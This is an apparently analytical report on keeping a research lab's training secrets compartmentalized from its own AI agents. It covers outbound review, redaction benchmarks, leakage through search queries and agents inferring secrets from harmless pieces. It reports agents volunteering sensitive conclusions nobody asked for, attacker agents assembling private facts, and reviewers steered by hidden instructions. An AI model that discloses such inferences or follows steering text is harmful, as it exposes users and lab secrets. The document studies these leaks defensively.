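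Users of a job service can also keep secrets from the people who run it. If a Tinker customer writes a custom loss function and runs it on their own machine, the service does not receive the function. ALPINE could use the same arrangement to keep a new training objective from the cluster's administrators.

The job service still has access to the complete run, so FrontierOrg must guard it as closely as it would an orchestrator. Its advantage is that it accepts only a few kinds of request and returns short, predictable answers. Those answers can still leak information, since the time each training step takes suggests the model's size.

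### The chance of losing the whole recipe

Suppose each of the four instances has a 5% chance of being compromised during the project, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets all four parts is 0.05⁴, or 6.25 in a million. If one orchestrator sees everything and has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that a thief gets the whole recipe is about 1%, which is 1,600 times as high. Dividing the work among eight instances would barely change that figure. FrontierOrg would do better to protect the orchestrator or replace it.

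Splitting the recipe makes a partial loss more likely. The chance that a thief compromises at least one of the four instances is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, compared with 5% for a single instance that holds everything. If each part is worth a quarter of the whole, the expected loss is 5% of the recipe's value either way. Splitting is therefore most useful when the complete recipe is worth much more than its parts separately.

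Stolen parts also accumulate. If the 5% risk applies to each month of a year-long project, each part has a 46% chance of being stolen during the project, and the chance of losing all four rises to about 4.5%. Shamir's shares avoid this problem because their owner can replace them with new shares of the same secret, and old shares do not combine with new ones. FrontierOrg cannot replace the parts of a recipe this way, because a stolen filtering rule still works months later.

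Long and colleagues do something similar for weights. They divide a model among several computers and regularly change the weights where one part meets the next. If V is the last matrix in one part and U is the first in the next, they choose a random invertible matrix T and make two replacements:

V → VT and U → T⁻¹U

The two changes cancel out, so the model gives the same answers, but parts stolen at different times no longer work together. In tests on models of up to about a billion parameters, changing the weights every 30 seconds added 3% to the response time. An attacker who tried to repair a mismatched set by fine-tuning needed at least 60% as much text as training from scratch. This protects the weights but doesn't hide the architecture, settings or data.

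The 6-in-a-million figure also depends on the four instances failing independently, which is unlikely if they share any of the following:

- **Weights.** Instances of one model have the same weaknesses.
- **Credentials.** An intruder who controls the token service, or the account that started all four instances, may not need to attack them individually.
- **Infrastructure.** A shared model server, log store or cluster administrator may have access to all four contexts.

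If a single event has a 0.5% chance of exposing all four instances, the risk to the whole recipe is at least 0.5%, or 800 times the independent estimate. Separate servers and token services reduce this risk. For the most sensitive compartments at ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend different vendors, manufacturing sources, cloud accounts or deployment pipelines, so that one compromised supplier is less likely to expose several compartments. Using a different model for each assignment would reduce shared weaknesses, but some instances would then have to use a less capable model.

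### Which research splits well

Work splits well when an agent can measure its success without knowing what the result is for. For example, an agent tuning a kernel, the low-level code for one operation on a chip, can check that the new code gives the same answer as the old code in less time. Evaluation also splits well, because a tester needs a model's answers or scores but not its training recipe.

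Data cleaning is slightly harder to separate. An agent can check whether a filter removes duplicates or broken text, but only training shows whether the filtered data makes a better model. A job service can provide that result as a single number.

Diagnosing a failed training run is hard to divide among agents. A sudden rise in the loss could come from a corrupt batch of text, a learning rate that is too high, a numerical error in the layer code or a faulty chip. It could also come from a combination, such as unusually long documents that trigger an error only in the new layer. The data instance would find nothing wrong with the documents, and the layer instance's tests might not include any that long.

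Oak Ridge did not expect its operators to solve such problems. Oak Ridge Today, citing the US Department of Energy, reports that the operators beat a group of scientists in a contest to run the machines. When something went wrong, the scientists spent too much effort working out why, while the operators alerted their supervisors. The operators could do this because someone else knew enough to diagnose the problem.

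FrontierOrg can narrow down a fault before showing anyone the whole recipe. The job service could replace the new layer, data and settings with standard versions in every combination, which takes eight runs. If training fails only when the new layer and new data are both present, the problem probably lies in how they interact. An instance cleared for LANTERN and SUMMIT could then investigate, and FrontierOrg could wipe that instance's context afterwards. Eight runs are practical for small tests but far too expensive at large scale, and some faults appear only at full scale. To diagnose those faults, FrontierOrg needs a few people who are allowed to see the whole recipe.

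## Checking what leaves a compartment

Some facts have to leave a compartment for research to work. The data team needs to know what kind of text the training recipe favors, and most agents need to search the web. A laboratory has to check both the answers that go to other compartments and the queries that go to outsiders.

### One transfer, step by step

Suppose a SUMMIT agent at FrontierOrg is deciding whether to collect more code as training data for the next run. It asks ALPINE how much code the new recipe can use. ALPINE's records show that the gains level off once code makes up about 20% of the training text, because the recipe's unusual optimizer learns repetitive text quickly. SUMMIT needs the figure but not the reason, which is part of the secret.

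| Step | What happens | Who can do it | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent states its task, the decision it faces and the form of answer it needs | The agent, using a form that software checks | The question reveals SUMMIT's own plans to ALPINE |
| Need | Someone decides whether the task requires the answer | Fixed rules for routine questions, ALPINE's owner for the rest | The owner approves out of habit |
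| Summary | A writer inside ALPINE answers the question | A researcher or an ALPINE agent | The writer explains the result as well as stating it |
| Review | A second reader compares the answer with a list of what ALPINE protects | An AI reviewer, then a person if the answer is free text | The reviewer misses a paraphrased secret |
| New label | Software replaces ALPINE's label with SUMMIT's | Fixed rules, after the reviewer approves | The new tier is too low |
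| Log | Software records the question, the sources, the exact answer and everyone who received it | Fixed rules | The log names the agent instance but not the person behind it |

The sanitized summary that reaches SUMMIT might be one sentence: "Raising code above about 20% of the text brings little further gain."

People, AI reviewers and fixed rules fail in different ways. ALPINE's owner understands why a fact matters, but she is prone to consent fatigue. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but hidden instructions in a request can steer it, and if it runs on the same model as the writer, it may miss the same problems. Fixed rules can't be persuaded, but they check only what someone can specify in advance, such as the length of an answer or the range of a number. A number in the permitted range could still be a secret setting.

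An AI reviewer has to read ALPINE's documents to recognize a secret, so it should run inside ALPINE. It also needs to see earlier answers given to the same project, because two answers that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret together.

### Five thousand requests a day

If FrontierOrg's agents make 5,000 requests a day and a person needs five minutes to review each one, the reviews take about 417 hours a day. If each reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, that requires about 70 full-time reviewers. Dividing them among four compartments would add 17 or 18 names to each 40-name list, which defeats much of the purpose of having lists.

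Most requests therefore have to end before they reach a person. One possible split is:

| Route | Requests | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses, because the task doesn't need the compartment | 1,000 | None |
| Software returns an answer that a reviewer has already cleared for the same audience | 1,500 | None |
| The answer is a yes, a no or a number, and the owner has approved the question in advance | 2,000 | 4 hours, to check 2.5% of them |
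| The answer is free text | 500 | 42 hours |

This reduces the work to about 46 hours a day. If agents save up related questions and a reviewer can check five answers together in ten minutes, the free text takes 17 hours instead of 42, and four reviewers could handle everything. To reduce the work further, the laboratory would have to let a model approve free text without human review.

### How reliably models redact

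*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested a similar task. It gave models 514 texts, mostly corporate and government emails, along with written security policies, and asked them to remove whatever the policies protected. Another model then checked which of 8,053 facts a reader could still infer.

| Method | Sensitive facts removed | Harmless facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking words (range for 11 models) | 36–52% | 73–85% |
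| One rewrite by GPT-5 | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| One rewrite by GPT-5-mini | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| Two rewrites by GPT-5-mini | 80.9% | 37.6% |

The last row shows the best removal rate in the test. If each fact had an independent 80.9% chance of removal, a text with five sensitive facts would lose all of them only about 35% of the time. Rewriting also introduced errors. In a check of GPT-4.1's rewrites, 3.36% of the statements had no support in the original. A false number in a summary could waste an experiment.

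When a small model received a text piece by piece, its removal rate fell from 64.1% to 55.2%, because it couldn't tell that later passages would make some early details sensitive. Jeon and colleagues warn against using such systems without human oversight when the stakes are high. The models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

A compartment can make the task easier by writing its answer to the question from scratch instead of editing an existing document, because an editor can leak a secret just by overlooking it, while a writer would have to add it.

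People also disagree about what to remove. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 people were asked to redact personal information. They matched the benchmark's labels for 89.4% of the clearly sensitive items and 94.1% of the clearly safe text, but only 47.7% of the items whose sensitivity depended on context. Leading models scored 0.81 on the same documents, and people scored 0.77. But redacting a context-dependent item neither raises nor lowers the score, so it doesn't show that models judge those items well. The sensitivity of most research facts depends on context. For example, a batch size can be harmless in one document and secret in another. Each compartment's owner should therefore write down what is secret, with examples, before any review begins.

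Adding more AI reviewers can make a check miss more sensitive text. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested models on 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House records, looking for internal deliberations that US law lets agencies withhold. It used a model small enough to run locally, because governments often can't send uncleared records to an outside company. With step-by-step reasoning and examples of past mistakes, the model found 80% of the sensitive sentences, and 54% of the sentences it flagged were sensitive. In a simpler setup with a majority vote among up to three agents, it found only 40% of the sensitive sentences.

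In that vote, the second agent saw the first one's verdict, and a sentence counted as sensitive only if it got two votes. A laboratory should instead hide each reviewer's verdict from the others and block an answer if any of them objects. Two independent reviewers that each miss 20% of secrets would together miss 4%, though two copies of one model would miss more. This rule blocks more harmless answers, but Larooij and Graus argue that missing a secret does more damage than redacting too much.

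### What declassification offices do

The US State Department already uses software to review secrets in bulk. Its diplomatic cables become public after 25 years unless a reviewer finds a reason to withhold them. According to GovExec (2023), the department trained a model on past human decisions to sort cables into three groups: those to release with high confidence, those to withhold with high confidence, and those a person should read. In a pilot with more than 78,000 cables from 1997, the model's decisions matched those of human reviewers about 96% of the time.

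The department then applied the method to 121,536 cables from 1998. The American Historical Association reports that reviewers first read a sample by hand and retrained the model on it, to reflect new topics and changes in what counted as sensitive. The model then did a year's work in 20 minutes, clearing 72,891 cables and marking 1,427 for continued protection. According to slides published by the National Academies, people then read a random 2.5% of the model's decisions, the department retrained the model, and people checked again. The slides list its final accuracy as 99%, plus or minus one percentage point. By June 2024, the software had reviewed 450,000 cables and reduced the number that people had to read by 80%, according to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024).

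These accuracy figures don't show what share of secrets the model would miss. The model cleared 98% of the 1998 cables it was confident about. If 98% of cables are harmless, a program that released everything would be right 98% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy could still release half of the cables that need protection. A laboratory should measure the share of secrets its reviewers miss, which requires planting known secrets among the test answers. It also has less room for error than the State Department, which reviews its cables when they are 25 years old.

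The three-way sort, the random checks and the decision to keep people involved are all worth copying, although government offices differ on how much software should do. ARLIS (2024), which studies declassification for the Defense Department, holds that people must remain at the center of the work, with technology only assisting them. A State Department official told Federal News Network (2026) that AI tools review cables faster and more consistently than a human team, and that the department needs them to keep up with a workload it expects to grow fivefold. Software can also withhold too much, a concern that Dent (2026), in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, raises about public records requests.

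### What web queries reveal

Agents send far more text to search engines than to other compartments, and nobody reviews most of it. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an outsider could learn from agents' search queries. The researchers, from the software company ServiceNow and several universities, built 1,001 chains of questions in which each answer leads to the next question. Most chains mix questions about a company's private documents with questions about public web pages. In one example, an agent finds in a private file that a grocery company's online traffic grew by 15%, then must search the web for the year when another figure was also 15%.

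An adversary model sees only the web queries, in order. It doesn't see the private documents, the agent's reasoning or its answers. The researchers measured three kinds of leakage:

- Intent leakage, in which the adversary works out what the agent is researching.
- Answer leakage, in which the adversary can answer a question about the private documents when someone asks it.
- Full-information leakage, in which the adversary states a true private fact without any such prompt.

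The main measure, privacy leakage, is the share of runs in which the adversary gets at least one private answer or fact fully or partly right. It counts leaks regardless of intent. The table shows the effect of telling each agent to avoid queries that might reveal private information.

| Model | Privacy leakage | With the privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 19.1% | 17.9% |
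| Qwen3-8B | 33.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 25.5% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 39.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.9% | 34.8% |

The instruction helped one model a great deal and another not at all. Where it helped, the agents mostly searched less often rather than wording their queries more carefully.

### Training an agent to search discreetly

Gurung and colleagues then trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. Rewarding it only for success at the task made it solve more chains but also leak more, partly because it sent about twice as many queries. Training it with their own method, Privacy-Aware Deep Research (PA-DR), kept nearly all of the gain in solved chains and removed most of the leakage.

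| Version of the model | Chains solved | Privacy leakage | Web queries per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained for task success | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained with PA-DR | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

PA-DR uses reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward. The first is for useful work at each stage. PA-DR scores individual steps, for example by whether a search found the needed document, and compares each one with other attempts in the same situation. A run can involve more than 30 model calls, so a single reward at the end would make it hard to tell which calls helped.

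The second is a penalty for leaking. A small classifier estimates the probability P that a set of queries reveals something private. Let w be the agent's latest batch of queries and W the recent queries including w:

direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

The penalty is the larger of the two costs. Suppose the latest batch of queries scores 0.3 by itself, the earlier queries score 0.4, and all of them together score 0.8. The direct cost is zero and the mosaic cost is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the agent loses 0.3 points for what the queries reveal together. When the penalty used the direct cost alone, leakage fell only to 15.1%.

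The trained agent learned to leave out identifying details. It named the company in 16.8% of its queries, down from 42.9%, and included a percentage in 5.3%, down from 17.3%.

Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger adversary, found more privacy leakage on 100 of the test chains: 52.0% for the original model, 75.7% after training for task success and 14.3% after PA-DR. The three versions ranked in the same order as before, so PA-DR had not merely taught the agent to fool the judge that produced its training labels. But Opus could still work out what the PA-DR agent was researching in 75.7% of runs.

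That last figure matters most for an AI laboratory. Gurung and colleagues treat intent as the mildest kind of leakage because the private facts in their work are mainly business figures, dates and names. But a laboratory's research question can itself be the secret, as when a query pairs two techniques that nobody has publicly combined. Leaving out the company's name helps little if the search provider knows whose account sent the query, and the agent can't leave out the techniques without making the search useless.

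The benchmark is also harsher than ordinary work because its designers kept web questions that tempted an agent to search with private information, so normal tasks may leak less. The adversary also saw each task's queries separately, whereas a search provider would see thousands of agents' queries mixed together, though it could collect them for months. The researchers trained only models of up to seven billion parameters, so they didn't test PA-DR on the much larger models that laboratories use.

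### Ways to look things up

A laboratory has four main ways to limit what its agents' searches reveal.

| Option | What an outsider can see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Offline copy of the literature | Bulk downloads on a fixed schedule | Misses anything outside the copied collections |
| Query broker | Edited queries from a shared account | Removes names more easily than ideas |
| Decoy queries | Real queries among false ones | The real idea is still there to find |
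| No external tools | Nothing from searches | The agent can't look up new work |

An offline copy of the papers is the best default. If FrontierOrg stores five million papers at two megabytes each, they take up 10 terabytes, which is cheap to store. A nightly update would leave agents about a day behind. The company has to download whole collections, whether or not anyone needs them, because fetching a paper when an agent requests it reveals the agent's interest. It can store software libraries and their documentation in the same way. Searches of the copy stay inside the company, but their logs still need the agent's label.

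Gurung and colleagues used a fixed collection of web pages in place of the live web, which kept their results consistent and training cheap. Their agents could search the collection much as they would the web. But the researchers had built the questions from pages in the collection, and real research will sometimes need a page that isn't in it.

A query broker, a service that removes the sensitive parts of an agent's query and sends the rest, can handle those cases. The same researchers tested two simple filters. Removing names and figures that the agent had seen in private documents reduced the original Qwen model's leakage from 34.0% to 11.6% without reducing the number of chains it solved. Removing every name and figure the software could detect reduced leakage to 3.8%, but the model then solved only 42.5% of chains. With PA-DR, the first filter reduced leakage to 2.0%.

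A broker that protects research ideas must recognize them and keep a record of the project's earlier queries. Detecting leaks is hard even with a list of the private facts. PA-DR's classifier had such a list, but it caught only 76% of the leaking sets of queries, and about three in eight of its warnings were false. A broker with such a list holds the secrets it protects, so each compartment should run its own broker.

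Decoy queries offer less protection than they seem to. If an agent sends nine false queries with each real one, an outsider who picks at random finds the real one 10% of the time. But real queries build on each other, so the false ones have to form believable projects too. A competitor with enough computing power could also test all ten ideas in small experiments. Decoys can hide which well-known topic interests a laboratory, but they don't hide a new combination of techniques well.

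Some agents need no outside access. An agent that tunes ALPINE's settings can work from the company's files, so FrontierOrg could withhold external tools from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tighten access in stages. At ISL3, browsers that handle secrets can reach only sites on a central list. At ISL4, the production systems that run the most sensitive work have no connection to the internet.

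ISL4 also bans the use of AI coding assistants hosted by outside companies for work with sensitive secrets. A request for coding help can reveal much more than a search query because it may include whole files. The same ban should cover an agent that calls another company's model as a tool. A leading laboratory can use its own model instead, and a smaller one can run an open-weight model on its own servers. Either way, the assistant still needs the compartment's label, because code can leave ALPINE without leaving the company.

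## Whether an agent can work out what it was not told

An agent in HARBOR may work out ALPINE's recipe even if a reviewer stops every message that states it. The agent can combine messages that passed review with files it is allowed to open and papers that anyone can read. This is mosaic inference, which means working out a secret from pieces of information that are each harmless. Gurung and colleagues showed that an outsider can do this with an agent's web queries. An agent inside the laboratory has much more information to combine, and access controls don't stop it because it never opens a forbidden file.

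### Secrets made of harmless parts

Database researchers studied this problem in the 1980s while designing multilevel databases, which hold records for users with different clearances. They distinguished two forms. In the inference problem, a user deduces a secret fact from facts they may read. Suppose a HARBOR engineer can see that a fully used cluster has 10,000 chips and that the projects visible to her use 7,000. She then knows that hidden projects use the other 3,000. In the aggregation problem, a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. The usual example is an intelligence agency's phone book. One number reveals little, but the whole book shows how large the agency is and how it is organized.

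If a database's designers know which facts lead to a secret, they can block the inference, for example by raising the classification label on one of those facts. They can block aggregation by limiting how many items one user may collect. Neither measure accounts for what the user has learned outside the database, which is a great deal in the case of a language model.

US secrecy rules call this problem classification by compilation. Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. FrontierOrg could adopt the same rule. Three documents would each stay open to HARBOR, but a report that combined them would get ALPINE's label.

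American agencies also use this reasoning, known as the mosaic theory, to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act. In a 2005 article in the Yale Law Journal, David Pozen accepted that the theory is essentially valid but criticized how agencies applied it. An agency could say that a harmless-looking document might help some adversary infer something sensitive when combined with other information, and it didn't have to identify the adversary or the other information. Nobody can disprove such a claim, so it can justify withholding almost anything. Pozen wanted courts to examine these claims more closely.

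The owner of a compartment faces the same temptation. ALPINE's owner could call every job log and budget sheet a piece of the mosaic, until HARBOR could read almost nothing. FrontierOrg should make her name the other pieces and the conclusion they would support. It can also test her claim by experiment, which a court cannot easily do. It could give some fresh agents the other pieces, give others the same pieces plus the disputed document, and compare how well each group guesses the conclusion.

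### How hints shrink the search

Suppose ALPINE's recipe consists of 12 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a certain optimizer. That makes 2¹² = 4,096 possible versions. A HARBOR agent comes across four hints during ordinary work:

| Hint | Choices it settles | Versions left |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model's layout, which HARBOR needs in order to run the model | 3 | 512 |
| The amounts of text ordered for each training phase | 1 | 256 |
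| The memory reserved for each training job | 2 | 64 |
| A note that two popular techniques did not help | 2 | 16 |

If a small training run costs $500, testing all 4,096 versions would cost about $2 million, but testing the last 16 would cost $8,000. A research agent with a modest computing budget could run those 16 tests without asking anyone.

The example assumes that the choices interact, so the agent has to test whole combinations. If each choice helped or hurt regardless of the others, the agent could settle all 12 without hints in 13 runs, one for a baseline and one for each change. Real recipes are also harder to search because many settings have more than two values, and some techniques help only in large models, where each test takes a lot of compute.

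A generalist agent can also make informed guesses about what to try, because it has read the public literature. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to solutions for eight machine-learning competitions, ran the changes, and asked five models to predict each result in advance. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt, but its predictions explained only about half of the variation in results.

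If an agent guessed each of ALPINE's 12 choices independently with 82% accuracy, its first guess at the whole recipe would be right about 9% of the time (0.82¹²), compared with 0.02% for a random guess. Testing that guess and every version that differs from it in one or two choices would take 79 runs and find the recipe about 63% of the time. The competition tasks were much simpler than training a leading model, so the true accuracy is probably lower, though it may be rising. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), models such as o3 did no better than chance at picking the better of two research ideas, but that was a different test, so comparing the two results gives only a rough sign of progress.

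Agents can also test some guesses without a training run. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes agents trying to train a small language model in fewer steps. Before starting a run, they often tested an idea separately, for example by simulating a new optimizer on artificial data. Such tests take little compute and would not appear in a log of training jobs.

### Failed experiments and budgets

When a choice has only two options, an agent can learn as much from a negative result as from a positive one, because ruling out one option leaves only the other. When ALPINE has picked one technique from a hundred, a single failure rules out only 1% of the possibilities. That gives the agent about 0.01 bits of information, compared with 6.6 bits for learning the answer. The agent would need many failures to narrow the choice substantially, and an experiment log contains many of them.

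In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such logs help. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, covering both training models and running finished ones. They asked a model to rank changes whose results it had not seen. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation to the real results.

| Records given to the model | Without records | With records |
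|---|---|---|
| From the same setting (average of five settings) | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| From other settings only (average of five settings) | 0.63 | 0.73 |

In one setting, the weakest of 13 models did slightly better with records than the strongest did without them. More reasoning helped much less than records did. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of experiments that brought no improvement, although they didn't measure how much those records help by themselves.

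This evidence is among the most relevant for a laboratory because the task is close to what a HARBOR agent would do with a partial copy of ALPINE's log. Deleting the successful experiment from the log does not make the rest harmless. Even a log from another team's model may help, so FrontierOrg should label a full experiment log at least as strictly as the findings it supports.

A compute budget reveals less detail, but it can show that a secret exists. If FrontierOrg cuts the planned cost of a model from $400 million to $267 million without lowering its performance target, anyone who sees both figures can infer that someone has made training about 1.5 times as efficient. An agent that knows an improvement exists has reason to search for it longer.

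### Drawing conclusions that nobody asked for

An agent may reveal a secret without looking for one. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 invented tasks, to measure this. In one example, a user asks for an expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar shows a lunch, the contact list identifies the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and the search history includes a query about non-compete agreements. The agent concludes that the user may be looking for a new job and says so in a report to the user's manager.

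Each task offers six tools, of which two to five each return information the task requires and a fragment of a sensitive conclusion. The fragments are enough to support the conclusion only when combined. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6%. Disclosure rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tools to 93.4% when it depended on five.

Telling four models to include only what the task required reduced disclosure only a little, from 89.4% to 87.1% with reasoning switched off and from 81.4% to 69.8% with it switched on. Extra training of one model lowered its disclosure rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of tasks. In 11% of the cases with reasoning switched on, the conclusion appeared in the model's written reasoning but not in its answer, so a laboratory also has to label reasoning logs.

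TOP-Bench measures whether agents volunteer a conclusion, not whether they can reach a difficult one. It uses fragments chosen to clearly support the conclusion and gives the agent access to all of them, so the results don't show how often agents would volunteer such conclusions in ordinary work. They still suggest that if a HARBOR agent notices ALPINE's technique while fixing something else, it may well mention it in its report.

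To find a person's name from scattered clues, an agent has to form a hypothesis and check it, much as it would to guess a recipe. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings from Netflix. Given two ratings with altered scores and dates, GPT-5 found the right person among 1,000 in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56.0% for the original hand-built method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. In a harder test, an agent with web access read 40 anonymous search histories, which the researchers had chosen for their distinctive clues, and correctly named 10 of the people behind them.

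Ko and colleagues also gave agents two small tables with one person in common and asked for an ordinary analysis. Without being asked, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. A privacy instruction reduced these rates to 7% and zero but made the analysis slightly worse. When the user asked for a named person, the same instruction stopped nearly all identification, but Claude's score for completing the task fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

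This kind of inference is also cheap. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that assembled personal profiles starting with little more than a name and an employer. It was over 90% accurate and took under ten minutes and less than $3 per profile. Public records can confirm a person's identity, but an agent that guesses an unpublished technique has to confirm it by experiment.

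### Finding a technique from a hint

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tests agents on real improvements to model training, drawn from a public contest to train GPT-2, a small language model, to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Some of their techniques, including the Muon optimizer, later helped train much larger models, so cheap experiments can uncover valuable secrets.

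Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the records into tasks. The agent gets the previous record's code and tries to match the next one. Its score is the share of the human speed-up that it recovers:

(old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record's time)

If the old record is 10 minutes, the new one is 8 and the agent reaches 9.2, it has recovered 40% of the improvement. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. The best agent recovered about 40% with a pseudocode hint that outlined the code change, and 46% when it also had a description in words and a short mock paper. One model, DeepSeek-R1, generally did worse with a single hint than with none, because it wrote faulty code when it attempted the more complex change.

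Those models date from early 2025 and are now far behind the best. The hints also described the improvement outright, whereas a HARBOR agent would see only indirect clues. The gap between having a hint and having none is the result that still matters, and it also appears in a test of older discoveries.

*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* tested three small models on 20 classic algorithms after unlearning had suppressed their recall of each one. The table shows how many algorithms each model recovered at least once in 128 attempts.

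| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 11 | 14 | 20 |

No model recovered nine of the algorithms without a hint. Gemma never found Strassen's fast method of multiplying matrices without a hint or with a general one, but it succeeded in 88% of attempts with step-by-step instructions. Such instructions nearly give away the secret, so the relevant results for compartments are those with general hints, which added only three algorithms per model. Much larger models would probably do better, but traces left by unlearning may have helped these models, and each task specified how efficient the answer had to be, which implied that a solution existed.

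Agents may also match a secret's results without finding the secret. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours and about $12,000 improving Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, using public data. Its average score on six tasks rose from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 scored by the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. The agents combined known methods and fixed problems they measured along the way. Their clearest limit was a lack of varied ideas, which fits Owen and Bye's finding that agents are weak at inventing techniques.

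None of these studies tests whether an agent can reconstruct a real secret from a laboratory's internal files. They suggest that current agents are good at connecting facts and testing a short list of ideas, but worse at finding an unfamiliar idea without a clue. Internal hints therefore matter most for secrets that are new combinations of known techniques, because an agent can list those combinations and test them.

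### When an agent finds the secret by itself

Suppose a HARBOR agent, asked to make a small model cheaper to run, tries changing how FrontierOrg trains it and discovers ALPINE's technique. The company should first find out whether the discovery was independent. If the agent's weights or context contained ALPINE's material, this was a leak, and the result should already have ALPINE's label. If they did not, the result gets HARBOR's label under the usual rule, and everyone in HARBOR may read about a technique that ALPINE is still keeping secret.

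US atomic energy law takes the opposite approach and treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, whatever its source. People call this information "born secret" or "born classified". In 1964, for the Nth Country Experiment, Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, hired young physicists with no background in weapons and asked them to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. According to the National Security Archive (2025), they produced a credible design after about three person-years of work.

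The physicists needed security clearances because the law made their own ideas secret. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that officials could reveal only that the experiment had used unclassified sources and that it had succeeded. Almost any further detail was classified. When the Department of Energy released the reports decades later, it withheld even the list of public works that the physicists had read, because the list would show a newcomer where to look. This is called classification by compilation. For the same reason, a log of the papers that ALPINE's agents open should carry ALPINE's label.

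A born-secret rule at FrontierOrg would apply ALPINE's label to any statement of ALPINE's technique, whoever wrote it. This would protect the secret against rediscovery, but someone with access to ALPINE would have to check every other team's work for matches. Enforcing the rule would also reveal the secret. If the company suddenly restricts one of HARBOR's findings, HARBOR's staff learn that the finding is important and that ALPINE probably already uses it.

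The Livermore staff worried about the same kind of signal. They kept the physicists apart from the rest of the laboratory and communicated with them only in writing, so that the physicists could not tell from someone's expression that they were on the right track. The committee in charge also agreed not to volunteer information.

FrontierOrg could try to hide the signal by also restricting some harmless findings at random. This has the same weakness as decoy queries, because the real secrets are still there to find. It also prevents HARBOR from using the harmless findings that are restricted.

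It works better to keep every new training result inside its team until a reviewer clears it for wider use, because people then can't infer anything about a particular result from a delay. Software can privately alert ALPINE's owner to a match. She can let the result stand under HARBOR's label, or invite the few people who have seen it into ALPINE. They already know the technique, so they learn from the invitation only that it matters. The company can then wipe the agent's context and move its logs to ALPINE.

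A company also has less power than a government to suppress a rediscovery, and even governments can fail. In 1979 the US government used the atomic energy law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. FrontierOrg can restrict what its own staff do with a discovery, but not what a competitor does after making the same discovery independently.

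### Which defenses help

**Limiting combined access** makes a secret harder to work out by keeping some of the hints from the agent. In the 12-choice example, every choice that the hints leave open doubles the number of versions to test. If HARBOR's agent never sees the note about failed techniques, it has 64 versions left instead of 16. But dangerous combinations are hard to identify. Ten kinds of document form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and an owner can't study them all. She should concentrate on combinations that come close to revealing a few of the most valuable secrets. Limits on internal files also don't remove the public information that an agent can combine with them.

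**Coarser answers** do little harm when the reader doesn't need precision. If FrontierOrg reported budgets in broad bands, such as $200 million to $500 million, readers would not see the cut from $400 million to $267 million. But HARBOR needs the exact layout of a finished model to run it, so the hint in the layout has to remain. A refusal can also give away the answer, as it would if ALPINE answered every question about optimizers except the one that names its own. ALPINE should refuse whole categories of questions, whether or not a particular guess is right.

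**Watching request patterns** can catch someone who deliberately collects pieces of a secret. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested this in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. An attacking agent questioned several defending agents in turn, each holding one table that was harmless on its own, to piece together a private fact. To make the test hard for the defenders, the researchers gave the attacker the right plan in advance. Across 119 scenarios, they measured how often the defenders stopped the attack and how often harmless questions of the same kind still succeeded.

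| Defense | Qwen3-32B: attacks stopped / harmless successes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| List of dangerous combinations and past questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Guessing what the questioner wants | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
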